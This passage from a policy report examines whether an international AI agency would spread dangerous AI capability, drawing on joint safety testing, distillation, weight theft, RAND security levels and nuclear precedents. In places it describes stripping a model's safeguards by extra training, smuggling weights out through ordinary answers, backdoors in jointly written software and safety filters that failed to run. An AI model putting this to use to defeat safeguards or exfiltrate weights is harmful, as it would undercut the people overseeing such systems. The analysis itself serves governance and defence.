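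We cannot yet say that the order has caused proliferation. European governments already had commercial reasons to want an AI industry, and a speech is weak evidence that a government will pay for a data centre. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes full technological independence as neither achievable nor a practical goal, and predicts that Europe will move more of its national security data to its own systems while commercial users keep American ones. It will take several years to learn whether any country built a frontier model because of what happened in June.

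An international body that rented access to American models would be exposed to the same kind of order. It could reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the weights in another country, but that would give thieves another place to attack.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government testing institutes have cooperated for longer than Glasswing's members but have shared much less. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

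The network has published three joint testing exercises. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts. Singapore led tests of whether agents would help with fraud or reveal private information, and Britain led tests of their hacking skills. The report lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

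The institutes assembled 158 tasks for the fraud and privacy strand. They adapted 148 from public test sets, and Kenya wrote the other ten. Participants translated the tasks into eight languages besides English. Singapore ran most of the tests, and reviewers who knew each language judged records of what the agents had done. The members therefore exchanged tasks, translations, instructions for reviewers and records of the agents' behaviour.

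Several choices limited the danger. The agents worked with simulated tools, so an agent that agreed to send stolen money could not send it. The report does not name the models, one of which already had open weights. Seah and colleagues were also more interested in how to test agents than in what these agents could do. The published accounts show no sign that anything sensitive leaked, though the people who wrote them were not looking for leaks, and the fraud and privacy tests contained little worth stealing.

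The hacking tests were potentially more sensitive. The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). People who run such tests learn how to set up a model to perform its best, which would also help someone misuse it. But the network published a report on the hacking tests too, so much of what the members learned is now public.

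The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss best practices and open questions in automated testing, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency. The US contribution drew on the work behind a draft guide that NIST has since released for public comment.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from judging results to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues see this as a weakness, because a country that depends on others to run its tests may be unable to repeat them or choose its own.

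The same division of labour is a safeguard against proliferation, because Kenya could contribute without receiving weights or a large computing system. If the network gave every member the means to test frontier models independently, members would also gain more of the equipment and tacit knowledge needed to use the models for other purposes. The increase might be small, since testing a model takes much less than training one, but the aim of independent testing still conflicts with the aim of limiting proliferation.

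The most sensitive testing takes place outside the joint exercises. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, for example, the UK institute and the US government both tried to defeat its safeguards. The network's good record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if ten countries regularly shared access to unreleased models.

### How capability spreads anyway

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to spread its capabilities, because nobody can recall the copies. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months, though the gap depends on the task. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, but describes them as unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

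Two estimates for Mythos Preview also point to a lead of months rather than years. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to 12 months, or eight to 14 months after the April announcement. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Neither figure directly measures the gap between open and closed models, because some companies that catch up may keep their weights private.

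Some of the capability was already widespread. According to The Next Web, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a discovery by Mythos. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw someone has already found is easier than searching a whole operating system for a new one. Still, an attacker with plenty of time might not need the best model.

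Closed weights do not prevent distillation. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American laboratories. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from inside China, but this rule is hard to enforce against someone with an account registered elsewhere. Copiers have many more opportunities when hundreds of millions of people can use a model than when only 200 organisations can.

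Attackers can also buy access from people who already have it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks with AI agents since September 2026 (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, so they evidently did not depend on a government sharing models with them. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

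Theft of a closed model's weights would be worse than any of this, because the thief would get the whole model. The intruders in the Discord case only gained use of a model, but they got in with a contractor's access and some guesswork, which reflects poorly on security around frontier systems.

Falling prices make all of these routes more useful. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs an attacker $13,000 this year would cost $1,000 next year. For the cost of training a model, Ho and colleagues cited an older estimate of a tenfold fall every two years, or about threefold a year.

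### Capacity without frontier models

The UN's scientific panel argued in a brief in November 2026, the day before the Barbados summit, that a government may not need a share in the most dangerous systems to benefit from AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel thinks countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build smaller ones for particular tasks. For instance, a country could adapt an open model to a local language at modest cost, with rented computers and carefully chosen local data. The panel considers data the most reusable investment and currently the least funded.

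If the panel is right, a body could offer poorer countries much of what they want without giving them frontier models, just as the IAEA ran projects in medicine and farming that were of little use for weapons. The comparison is inexact because a general-purpose open model can do harmful things that a radiotherapy machine cannot, and engineers who learn to adapt such a model to Swahili also learn most of what they need to remove its safeguards. But the model's weights are already public, so the body would be adding only skill.

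The brief also leaves some needs unmet. A small model trained to identify crop diseases will not find flaws in a bank's software before an attacker with a frontier model does. To defend against the newest systems, a country may need access to a comparable model, or at least to the software fixes made by someone who has one.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding signatories and a headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai, could become a large provider of this kind of help. Tanner and colleagues report that China's planning agency has published examples of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries, and that a Chinese research academy has invited organizations around the world to pool their methods for testing models. None of this involves handing over an unreleased frontier model, but the organization could still speed up the spread of capability by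 helping members obtain chips, train engineers and use Chinese companies' open models.

It might also affect demand, though the direction is hard to predict. Members that can rely on Chinese help may see less need for their own frontier programmes, but a government that fears both an American export order and dependence on China may decide that neither supplier is safe.

### What a body would add

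So much already spreads that a world with a sharing body should be compared with today's world, not with perfect secrecy. The table shows what a sharing body would likely add through each route.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What a sharing body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A model that nobody can withdraw | Nothing to models already public, but chips and training would help more people use them |
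| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | New opportunities to copy, mainly for models that the public cannot use |
| Resold or borrowed accounts | Use of a hosted model until its owner notices | More account holders and more contractors |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, without reliable safeguards | Another target, if the body holds its own copy |
| Falling prices | More use for the same money | Cheap use somewhat earlier, if the body subsidises it |

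The added risk also depends on how many organisations already have access. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance a year of letting outsiders in, independently of the others. If only the developer has the model, adding 20 governments raises the yearly chance of a leak from 0.5% to 10%. If 200 organisations already have access, about as many as Glasswing had in June, adding the same 20 governments raises it from 63% to 67%. The governments would add more risk if they had worse security than the companies, or if one of them joined in order to misuse the model.

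The harm from sharing a restricted model is also limited by how soon open models catch up. If they match it nine months after its launch, a body that starts sharing it after three months can spread the capability at most six months early. Attackers can do a lot of damage in six months, particularly while most of the known flaws are unfixed. Defenders can also use that time to get ahead of attackers, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

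A careful body would probably add little to the spread of dual-use capability by providing hosted access to models that hundreds of companies already use. It could add much more by distributing weights or training methods for a system that outsiders would otherwise need years to match. Training engineers falls somewhere in between. It is slow to produce a dangerous capability by itself, but the engineers can use their skills on every open model released afterwards.

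## Expert assessments of AI cooperation and of the nuclear comparison

Much of the debate about what an international AI body would spread relies on expert judgement. Experts can consider details that no regression includes, such as what an inspector would see inside a data centre. But a reasoned prediction is weaker evidence than an observed result, and agreement among experts means less when the same people contribute to several assessments. Robert Trager, for example, co-wrote *The IAEA Solution* and two of the most detailed assessments of AI cooperation.

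*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of rivals working together on four kinds of safety research. The 22 authors work at Western universities, think tanks and non-profits, and none lists a Chinese employer. They used basic ideas from game theory to draw up a list of risks, then judged each kind of research against it. They did not survey other specialists or check their ratings against the results of past projects. They also left the benefits for later work, so the research they rank as safest may not be the most worth doing.

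### Research ties between the United States and China

American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than those from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had kept that position, although their chart leaves out the incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024. Most AI safety papers by American researchers have no foreign co-author.

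Companies have also built ties with China. Microsoft opened a research laboratory there in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that lets engineers train neural networks with many more layers. The laboratory helped China's technology industry, but developers everywhere could use the published design.

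The US and Chinese governments have had much less contact on AI. Their presidents first discussed it at a summit in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it. That November, the presidents agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

These ties suggest that joint safety research would add to a large existing flow of knowledge. Nobody has measured how much either country gained from that flow, so it may have done harm. Much of it also dates from when few officials saw AI as a security matter. Bucknall and colleagues caution that precautions that seemed adequate then may no longer be enough.

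### Four risks in four kinds of research

Joint safety research could advance the global frontier of AI, because safety and capability often improve together. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models both less harmful and more useful. Joint research could also help a rival more than oneself. Both outcomes are forms of the supply effect.

The other two risks are closer to leakage and diversion. First, researchers might have to reveal secrets about something other than AI. For instance, they would need to know a power grid's weaknesses to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to it. Second, a partner could use the project to cause harm, perhaps by misusing shared computers or by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software to gain secret access.

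The table summarises how Bucknall and colleagues judged each area.

| Research area | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival more | Exposing secrets | Opening a way to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely when they only confirm known facts | Low if both sides agree what to check | Inspectors may see a data centre's hardware and security | A partner could plant a flaw that hides its own cheating |
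| Shared protocols | Low, because they record existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides know the subject | Low if they avoid national security details | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because the same tools serve ordinary AI development | Possible, but partners may notice a rival's progress on a shared system | Depends on how far it builds on national systems | Considerable, through misuse of computers or hidden backdoors |
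| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers chase a better score | Serious for methods that draw out a model's best performance | Serious for hacking tests, slight for tests of false or biased content | Slight for shared question sets, greater for joint tests that need access to models |

Verification was assessed favorably because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. An evaluator might try to find out what data a company used to train a model, whereas a verifier would check whether the company had trained a particular model on a particular dataset. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals also have a special reason to develop verification methods together, because each is more likely to trust a method it helped to build. They could publish the software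 and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They involve little risk because writing them requires no access to anyone's models. Some could even reduce leakage. For example, developers might agree on how to protect model weights and how an outsider could check that protection, without revealing the weights or the details of their own defences.

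Evaluations look less safe because a good test gets the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some models. A similar technique for a dangerous task would help someone who wanted to misuse a model. A reliable test of whether a model can design a pathogen would also show a hostile developer how close its model was to being able to do so.

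Governments have nevertheless done much of their practical cooperation on evaluations. By this analysis, the international network of testing institutes chose cautiously when it ran fraud and privacy tests, but its hacking tests were more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues recommend taking more care with evaluations and shared infrastructure, not avoiding them.

The ranking has two limits when applied to an international body. It concerns research into verification methods, and using those methods could still expose the secrets that Coe and Vaynman worried about. It also assumes that rivals know roughly as much as each other. Engineers in a country that has never trained a large model could learn a good deal from a protocol that contains nothing new to an American or Chinese laboratory.

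### The case against the nuclear comparison

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres both suggested an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis soon objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They argued that a bomb needs special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, while AI is mostly software, which leaves no such traces and has uses throughout society. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That judgement predates models that can find and exploit serious software flaws, but their argument about materials doesn't depend on it.

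Klyman and Piliero (2024) added in *AI and the A-bomb* that nothing separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones the way enrichment does for nuclear technology. A system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private companies also lead the field, having built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, compared with two built by governments.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest version of the argument. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel that works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Nuclear suppliers can control enriched uranium and plutonium, but AI has no real equivalent. The article recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026)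 makes a related point about inspection, arguing that an "IAEA for AI" might copy the agency's form without its "epistemic foundation", its basis for knowing what states are doing.

Most of these assessments are short policy commentaries that reason from the properties of AI and nuclear technology. They make a good case that AI would be harder to control than nuclear material. But a technology that is hard to control can still spread very little through an international body if recipients could easily get it elsewhere. Each difference between AI and nuclear technology therefore needs to be tested separately to see whether it affects how much capability such a body would spread.

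### How each difference changes the risk

Model weights are easy to copy, which raises the risk from any body that holds them, though not from one that only writes standards. Even with designs stolen from Urenco, Pakistan still had to build an expensive enrichment programme. Someone who steals weights gets a finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Klyman and Piliero note that it is also easy and cheap to remove a model's safeguards with some extra training.

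AI has no step comparable to enrichment, which makes diversion easier, although the line between civilian and military nuclear technology is not as clear as critics suggest. Klyman and Piliero describe reprocessing as unique to bomb-making, but Eurochemic reprocessed fuel for use in civilian reactors. Even so, a supplier can provide a reactor and its fuel while refusing to provide an enrichment plant. A body that shares a capable model cannot give its members the chemistry needed for medicines while withholding the chemistry needed for poisons. If it hosts the model instead, it can refuse dangerous requests, which partly restores the separation, but only while its filters work.

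Private leadership in AI probably reduces the added risk that an international body would spread dual-use capability. Companies want customers, so they spread many capabilities before any such body gets involved. Governments can also punish a company more easily than they can punish another state. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that even places well behind in technology can fine a company like Google billions of dollars. But they doubt that governments will remain in the background, and the US export-control order of June 2026 supports that doubt. If governments took over the leading projects, an international body would deal with states that have armies and secrets to protect.

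Wide use has a similar effect for models that are already public, but having many ordinary users makes it harder to notice the few who do harm.

Another difference, according to AI Frontiers, is that even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. A body may therefore be able to share older models without much changing the military balance, much like the leader in Stafford and Trager's pact. This is less reassuring about crime, because an attacker may not need the newest model to break into a hospital that runs outdated software.

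The main reply to the critics is that AI also depends on scarce physical resources. Klyman and Piliero accept this themselves, since only a few countries make chips powerful enough to train advanced models. ASML is the only company that makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Chips can't be copied like files, and large data centres are hard to hide. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a proposal for a running ledger of all chips suitable for advanced training, which would make a secret programme harder to supply.

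AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have already taken advanced chips into China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Falling costs are probably the most serious problem. Inspectors might be able to find any training run that costs $100 million, but at the rate of decline that Ho and colleagues cited, a run that produces the same model would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Counting chips can therefore delay the spread of a given capability but not prevent it indefinitely. It is also of limited use once weights have leaked, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

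The owner of a hosted AI model can cut off a user within minutes, and the user keeps only past answers and perhaps a distilled copy. The IAEA could not take back what its fellows had learned or prevent a country from keeping a reactor it had built. In this respect, an AI body that offered only hosted access could be safer than the IAEA's assistance programme, while one that handed out weights would be more dangerous. The critics' arguments mostly concern weights, so they are of little use in assessing hosted access.

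### Three regimes compared

Emery-Xu and Trager had previously modelled technology races with Park. In a 2024 paper, they and Richard Jordan asked which international regimes could govern powerful military AI. They sorted the options by who would enforce the rules and at what stage, then looked for weaknesses from the point of view of a state worried about its security. They also compiled a list of arms control agreements since 1868. The paper has no formal model, so its conclusions rest on this reasoning and on historical precedent.

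The proposed NPT+ regime is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few major powers would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it, and compensate other countries, for example with hosted access. Inspectors would mainly track goods that cross borders, which is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a great power's laboratories. One state can start such a regime alone through export controls.

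Club members could still race one another. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra warheads added little to their security, which helped them agree to limits. If each advance in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, even a small group of members will keep taking risks. The regime may also weaken over time, because governments tend to excuse their friends and companies want to sell. After the Cold War, for example, a looser system replaced the West's strict export controls.

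A second option is a verified limit on what anyone, including the leading states, may develop. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers had accepted such a limit on a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. States banned biological weapons in 1972, but British analysts had judged that such weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of hydrogen bombs. The United States accepted limits on missile defences that same year and withdrew from the treaty once the technology began to look viable.

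This argument depends largely on the words "without having a substitute". The paper's list includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections, and the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and allowed inspectors to check. Both countries still had other nuclear weapons. Great powers have therefore accepted intrusive inspection, but not of weapons they considered indispensable. Whether they would consider advanced AI indispensable is a matter of judgement.

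Verified limits could also worsen proliferation, because holding the leaders back gives other countries time to catch up. If the agreement then failed, many countries might be close to a dangerous capability at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore ask how long a state that cheated would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether other states could detect and stop the cheating in that time.

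An international monopoly would give a single body control of the most dangerous technology, much as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. The body might control the supply of advanced chips and keep its training methods secret. As in the 1946 plan, inspectors would not have to judge what a large national project was for. If the body was far enough ahead, rivals might not try to catch up.

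Most governments would want to know who controlled such a body before joining. A state or group of states that captured it would gain enormous power, and poorer countries would have good reason to fear exclusion. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that each major power could hold a key, with every key needed to start a training run. The body could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them. These measures guard against a takeover, but they would not prevent an employee from copying the model weights.

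The monopoly might also need more inspection than its supporters hope. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, discusses a similar plan in which only a joint laboratory could work on superintelligent AI. The plan would depend on verification, because other countries would have to be able to detect unauthorised projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that a monopoly would need global verification if even modest AI helped people make biological weapons. The monopoly's lead could also be hard to maintain, given how closely open-weight models follow closed ones.

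Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible of the three, but think it is too early to tell which would work best. They also warn that a monopoly could arise without any agreement, if one country or company pulled far enough ahead.

Wasil used case studies to examine what happens when a state breaks the rules. IAEA inspectors found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the UN Security Council responded with sanctions. The sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States left it two years later. In 2021 the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council prevented stronger action. Wasil concludes that inspectors provide valuable information, while enforcement depends on the great powers. Because Wasil chose cases of suspected cheating, the cases cannot show how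 many states inspection deterred from cheating.

Time is another difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is advancing much faster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) presents the IAEA more favorably as a model of shared oversight, and argues that restricting access to models may make them less safe. It cites a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened agency, which the United States and China would start negotiating immediately so that a first version could exist by 2028.

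### Views from Russia, China and the head of the IAEA

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. In comments for Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Kozyulin said that verification was practically impossible because advanced projects may be secret, users are numerous and dual-use technology spreads quickly. The comments were a brief reply to a journalist and were not based on technical analysis. The argument is strongest against a comprehensive ban, which Kozyulin had in mind, and weaker against a limit on only the largest training runs, which would involve far fewer sites.

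Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is also sceptical. In an interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said that algorithms were too complex for anyone to put Russian, Chinese and American developments "in one bag" and pretend to govern them. He still wanted some common criteria and minimum guarantees from leading companies, and compared this to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. His position is therefore less sweeping than the Russian headline, which describes him as opposing global control of AI.

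Three months earlier, Grossi had told an American audience that international agencies with a narrow, clear task tend to work very well, according to a transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. Grossi mentioned AI only in passing, as a bigger debate. The two statements are consistent if an AI agency has a limited job, such as setting criteria for tests. Grossi knows from experience how hard inspection is, but was also running for UN Secretary-General, a post that requires the Security Council's recommendation, and so had reason not to propose strict controls on American, Chinese or Russian AI.

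A Chinese-led group is more favourable to the comparison. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) calls for a UN-centred system and treats the IAEA's combination of inspection and technical assistance as a useful model. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Chinese companies including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and from institutions in countries such as Russia, Brazil and Sri Lanka.

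The group argues that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. Some of the contributing companies would benefit if the controls ended, but the group cites an article from Brookings, an American think tank, and critics of the nuclear comparison make a similar argument about chips. If the claim is right, sharing AI is less dangerous, and access to it is less valuable as a reward for accepting inspections.

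## Design features that raise or lower the risk of diversion

The founders of an international AI body would have to decide what it shares, where it keeps the rest and who gets access to either. The evidence on these choices comes from nuclear history, the security of AI companies and specialists' judgement. Most of the choices affect supply or leakage. Few reduce demand, and some of the strictest could increase it.

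### What the body shares

The table lists five things a body could share, from the easiest to take back to the hardest.

| What the body shares | What a recipient keeps after a cut-off | What it takes to end the recipient's use |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | Past findings, which often go out of date | The body sends no more |
| Hosted access | Saved answers, skill in using the model, perhaps a distilled copy | The owner closes the account |
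| A sealed model | A working machine on the recipient's own territory | Someone disables the machine or removes it |
| Weights | A complete model that it can copy and alter | Someone finds and deletes every copy |
| Training methods | Knowledge that helps it build later models | Nothing can |

A body that shares only results would run the model itself. It might, for example, send a member a list of flaws in the software its hospitals use. The member could use the list to attack others with the same software, but only until engineers repair the flaws, and the list would not help it find new ones. However, the body would have to do all the work, and each member would have to reveal which systems it depends on.

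Hosted access increases supply more, because members can ask their own questions. The owner can stop misuse at any time but has to notice it first. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons failed to run on some of Anthropic's traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. A body would need to test its filters and logs regularly.

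A sealed model would run in the member's own country, on hardware that prevents the operator from reading the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests this for sensitive national security sites, where the protected areas in today's processors are not secure enough. It would suit governments that refuse to send secret data abroad. But like Urenco's black boxes, the seal protects the design more than it controls how the model is used, and the body might not see what the operator asks the model. The agenda describes only what such hardware could do, and there is no record yet of how well it resists a government with years to open it.

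Handing out weights removes most of the remaining control, including, as Google DeepMind (2025) notes, most safeguards. Many safeguards are part of the weights or closely tied to them, according to *AI Security Priorities*. A member that leaves could promise to delete its copy but could not prove that it had no others.

Training methods are even harder to take back, because people remember them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compares stealing methods with stealing weights. Stolen weights are useful immediately but provide only one model, which will become outdated, whereas a stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains. For instance, someone who had learned early how to train models on people's ratings could have made all their later models much more useful.

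A recipient without chips, data and good engineers can make little use of methods itself, although it could sell them to someone who has all three. A small country could therefore do more immediate harm with model weights, while a large one might gain more from methods.

### Where the body keeps the weights

Hosted access protects a model only if nobody can steal the weights from the host. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. It also identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose head co-wrote the report.

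| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but better access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
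| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

An international body would probably need at least level 4, because its models would interest the intelligence services of every excluded country and some member countries. Nevo and colleagues estimated that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year.

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that companies do not publish the security level they have reached, and says that model weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. These judgements suggest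 progress, but neither comes from a published audit.

The companies' policies describe their security goals more than their results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, explains that Google now sets "Security Level 2+" for models that people could seriously misuse, which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. The 2025 version reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This test is reasonable for a company whose rivals are equally exposed, but an international body that used it might be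 no safer than the industry it was meant to improve on.

Insiders are a particular concern for an international body because many of its employees would come from governments with an interest in its secrets. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working under pressure from a state, from the threats that its main security standard had to stop. An international body could not make the same exclusion. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders and recommends RAND's security level 4 to the whole industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

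Engineers are working on the higher security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence and for shielding equipment so that nobody can pick up its signals from outside. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses theft in which the weights are smuggled out gradually in the model's ordinary answers. It proposes checking the answers for signs of this, to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

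Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the five levels to training methods, think some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without a government's help. An international body has no intelligence service of its own, so it would have to rely on the agencies of one or two members, and the other members might consider those agencies the most likely thieves.

Keeping the weights at one site reduces leakage because, with several sites, an attacker can choose the weakest. Belfield favours a partnership led by the United States that would carry out the largest training runs at a few heavily guarded facilities. Using one site also makes the body dependent on the host country, which could seize the site or cut off foreign users, as the United States did to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The body could keep an encrypted backup in another country and divide the key among several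 members, so that the second host could not use the copy alone. But the backup would help little in a crisis unless that country also had enough chips to run the model.

### Who joins and on what terms

A body limited to countries that already build frontier AI would have fewer people to watch and, like Urenco, would teach its members relatively little. But it would exclude the countries that most need help and give them no reason to abandon their own plans. Universal membership would include those countries, but also the governments most likely to divert what they receive.

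Tiered membership is a possible compromise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests how to set the tiers. The institute is an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and supervise smaller ones. Members could normally sell one another AI chips, as long as the coalition tracked the chips. They would need the consent of every government on the executive council to sell chipmaking equipment, and the council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

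Scher and colleagues treat chips and chip factories differently because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. They worry about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. A sharing body could likewise set a stricter test for anything that stays useful longer after a member leaves. It might then offer hosted access to almost every member and model weights to few or none.

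Conditions on membership can reduce demand if governments want what members receive. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified regulation should be able to import the most advanced chips. Threatening to withhold chips may be more effective than threatening to withhold nuclear equipment, because fewer companies make them. According to Belfield, only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas each type of nuclear equipment that needs an export licence has between six and 59 manufacturers. However, giving countries chips as a reward also increases supply.

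Ho and colleagues suggest an incentive that transfers no technology. Countries could refuse to import AI from places that an international body had not certified, much as they turn away flights from places that fail aviation standards. This would put pressure mainly on countries that export AI and would have little effect on a government that wanted a dangerous system only for its own use.

Suspension rules need to work quickly. The IAEA took 17 months to restrict its projects in Iran after its board found a breach. The draft treaty would let the head of the coalition's technical body tighten some limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A sharing body could let its director suspend a member on the same terms. But a mistaken suspension, even for a month, would show every other member how easily it could lose access.

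The voting rule also affects the risk of diversion. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls, all decisions require consensus. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the control lists. In a body that shares technology, requiring unanimity to grant access means that a deadlock prevents further sharing, but requiring it to withdraw access lets a suspect member keep the technology if one ally objects to the withdrawal. Access that expires every year unless members renew it would avoid this second problem, although it would also let any member punish a rival by blocking renewal.

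A departing member may not follow the body's exit rules. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but Wasil and colleagues note that this became harder to confirm. A body that provides hosted access can enforce its exit rules by closing accounts, but if it has distributed weights, it must rely on the departing member's promise. The IAEA's fuel bank attaches safeguards that follow its uranium wherever it goes, and inspectors can check the uranium by weighing it, but they have no way to count the copies of a model's weights.

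The founders should also decide in advance what happens if the body dissolves. Otherwise the country that hosts the computers may keep the models, much as host countries could have seized the Atomic Development Authority's plants under the 1946 plan. Observers from several members could watch the staff delete the weights, but this would not remove copies made earlier.

### Who works there

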